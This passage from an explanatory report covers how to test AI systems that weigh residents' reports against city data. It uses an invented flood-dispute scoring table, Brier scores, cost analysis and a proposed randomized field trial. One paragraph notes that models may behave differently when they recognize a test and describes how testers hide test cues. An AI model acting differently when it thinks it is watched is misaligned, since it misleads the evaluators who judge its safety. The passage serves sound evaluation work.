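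Every version should run several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve benchmarks for AI agents that work with maps and satellite data. Only one repeated its runs, and none measured calibration.

### Scoring eight invented disputes

Suppose developers want to build on eight fields. The data suggest that each field stays dry, but a resident says it floods. Four of the residents are right. The table shows one system's estimates of the chance of flooding before the resident's report, after it, and after the same report under a different name.

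| Field | Floods? | Before | After | Other name | Flagged conflict? | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10% | 80% | 70% | Yes | Refuse | 0 |
| B | Yes | 20% | 70% | 60% | Yes | Refuse | 0 |
| C | Yes | 30% | 60% | 40% | No | Refuse | 0 |
| D | Yes | 20% | 30% | 20% | No | Visit | 10 |
| E | No | 10% | 20% | 20% | Yes | Visit | 10 |
| F | No | 20% | 60% | 60% | Yes | Refuse | 20 |
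| G | No | 20% | 30% | 20% | No | Visit | 10 |
| H | No | 30% | 30% | 30% | Yes | Visit | 10 |

If an estimate above 50 percent counts as siding with the resident, the system is right about six of the eight fields, an accuracy of 75 percent. A system that always sides with the resident scores 50 percent because it is right only about fields A to D. A system that never does so is right only about the other four, so it also scores 50 percent. It would get a perfect score if every report in the test were false, as would the system that always sides with the resident if every report were true.

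The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between the estimate and the outcome, where a field that floods counts as 1 and a dry one as 0. Field A contributes (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and field F contributes (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. The average over all eight fields is 0.17, compared with 0.345 before the reports, so the system made good use of them overall. A perfect score is 0, and estimating 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Always estimating 100 percent scores 0.5 on this set, as does always estimating zero.

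The system raised its estimates by an average of 40 points after true reports and 15 points after false ones, so its difference in updating was 25 points. The difference would be zero for a system that never changes its estimates. It would also be zero for a system that jumps to 100 percent every time, because that system raises its estimates by an average of 80 points after both kinds of report.

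**Identity gap.** Changing the name lowers the estimates by an average of 7.5 points. On field C, it would also change the decision from refusing permission to sending an inspector. Unlike the credibility gap, this gap can be measured without knowing how reliable either speaker is. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so the testers should also report the average absolute gap.

All eight fields involve a conflict, and the system failed to flag three. To measure false flags, the testers need cases with no conflict. If the system flagged two of eight such cases, its false-flag rate would be 25 percent.

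**Cost of decisions and deferrals.** As in the earlier building example, approving a field that floods costs 100 and refusing a dry one costs 20. Here, a visit always finds the truth and costs 10, including the delay. With these costs, the system should order a visit when its estimate of the flood risk is between 10 and 50 percent and refuse permission above that. Its decisions cost 60 in total, including 40 for visits. Visiting every field would cost 80. Always yielding to the testimony would also cost 80, while never yielding would cost 400, although both policies are equally accurate.

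If the system passes a case to an official instead, the cost should include the official's time and mistakes. Semenov and Dorofeev use a simpler scale that gives up to 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and as low as −1 for a wrong answer. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average even though it abstained on 13 of the 32 tasks. The scale discourages reckless guesses, but it can't show whether a city would be better off paying for a visit.

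A balanced set exposes one-sided systems, but it doesn't predict what a system will cost in use. Suppose only one in five of the reports that contradict the city's data is true. If the system kept making the same kinds of decision, it would cost an average of 10.5 per field, slightly more than the 10 it would cost to visit every field without a system, even though it looked cheaper on the balanced set. Calibration also depends on how common true reports are, so the testers should tell the model their proportion in the set.

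### What could distort the results

A model's training data may include how a dispute ended. Most large models were probably trained on text about Flint's water, and some may have been trained on text about Malawi's maize. Changing the names may not hide such a well-known story. Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote new questions from survey and development data, such as what share of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, because the training data was unlikely to include them in that form. For planning disputes, unpublished inspection files are safer than news stories, and disputes that ended after the model's training are safer still. If the agent can search the web, the test also has to turn search off or limit it to pages from before the outcome.

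The recorded outcomes may be wrong. In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the model's apparent errors and traced 28 to incorrect or noisy labels in the test data. If 10 percent of a test's outcomes are wrong at random, a system that judges 80 percent of disputes correctly will score only about 74 percent. Mistakes that favor one side distort the results more. An inspector who visits in a dry summer will record some true flood reports as false, so a system that distrusts residents will score higher than it should.

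Disputes often stay doubtful because both sides have good evidence, so dropping every doubtful case would leave an easy test set. A second inspector could visit a sample of sites without seeing the first inspector's result. Where doubt remains, the testers can record an outcome as, for example, 80 percent likely and check whether the ranking of the models depends on that estimate.

Models may behave differently if they recognize a test. Semenov and Dorofeev removed the scoring rules and any mention of a simulation from what the models saw, and presented the records as an ordinary data service. A planning test could use the city's real forms, with their usual typing errors and irrelevant attachments. The altered copies of a dispute should never appear in the same conversation, since two identical reports under different names would reveal that it is a test. A model may still recognize the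 test, so the testers should compare its behavior there with its behavior in ordinary work.

A harder problem is whether to judge an update by its outcome or by the evidence the model had. Ashkinaze and colleagues proposed that a model should change its answer more when a claim brings it closer to the truth, and keep a correct answer when someone contradicts it. Most of the 299 American users they surveyed agreed. Shapira and colleagues argue instead for judging an update by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer.

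Shapira and colleagues are right about single cases. In the flooded-street example, a report justified raising the estimate from 5 to 51 percent. Nearly half of such reports are false, so one false report doesn't show that the system was wrong to raise its estimate. A system that stayed at 5 percent would look better in that case only by luck.

Over many cases, luck averages out, so outcomes are a fair test of how well a system uses evidence. If 51 percent of such reports are true, a system that always assigns them a probability of 51 percent will have an average Brier score of about 0.25 (lower is better). One that assigns 90 percent will score about 0.40, and one that stays at 5 percent will score about 0.46.

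The difference in updating needs more careful interpretation, because no system can respond differently to true and false reports that look exactly alike in the files. A difference of zero may therefore result from the files rather than the system. Experienced inspectors could work through the same files to show how much difference is achievable. The testers could also add invented cases that state every rate, so that Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate whatever the outcome.

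### A field trial

Old disputes may not resemble the ones a city will face next year, and a city's archive contains only the disputes that someone settled. A field trial avoids both problems. It also avoids the risk that the answer was in the model's training data, because nobody knows the answer until an inspector visits the site.

Angelidis and colleagues propose introducing AI agents for disaster mapping in stages. An agent would first pass a benchmark, then work through archived emergencies, then run during live events without anyone using its output, and finally produce maps for experts to check. A city could follow the same order and hold its trial at the third stage, while staff handle reports as usual.

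Suppose residents' reports contradict the city's data 4,000 times in six months, and the city can make 400 extra visits. For every conflict, the system records its estimate, any flag it raised and what it would have done. A computer then picks 400 conflicts at random, regardless of the system's estimates or how implausible the reports seem to staff. Inspectors are told what to look for and where, but not who reported it or what the system predicted. They visit within a day or two, before the evidence changes.

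Reports of immediate danger get a crew right away, outside the random draw. The analysis can include them by counting each one once, while each randomly chosen report stands for about ten others. Without that weighting, dangerous conditions would seem far more common than they are.

The visits would show what share of the reports that contradict the data are true. The city could then check the system's calibration and compare the cost of the system's choices with that of the staff's actions. With 200 visits in each of two districts and about 30 percent of reports true, the city could easily miss a difference between the districts of less than about 13 percentage points. Visits to a smaller random sample of places that nobody reported would show how many problems residents leave out.

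The city can run the identity test by giving the system copies of real reports with only the names changed. The copies would never go to staff, so they wouldn't waste inspectors' time as fake complaints would.

If the system does well, a second trial could measure whether its flags help people make better decisions. The city would randomly choose which teams see the flags. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individual reports, because staff who see flags on half their cases may start looking for similar conflicts in the rest. The city would then compare how many real problems each team found per visit, how quickly it fixed them and how many residents got a reply.

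Visits usually come too late to check heating complaints, so the city could lend temperature sensors to a random sample of tenants who report a problem. The sensors would show only whether the heat fails again.

The city should also publish the pass mark before the first visit, much as Portland's planners wrote theirs into the contract for their travel model.
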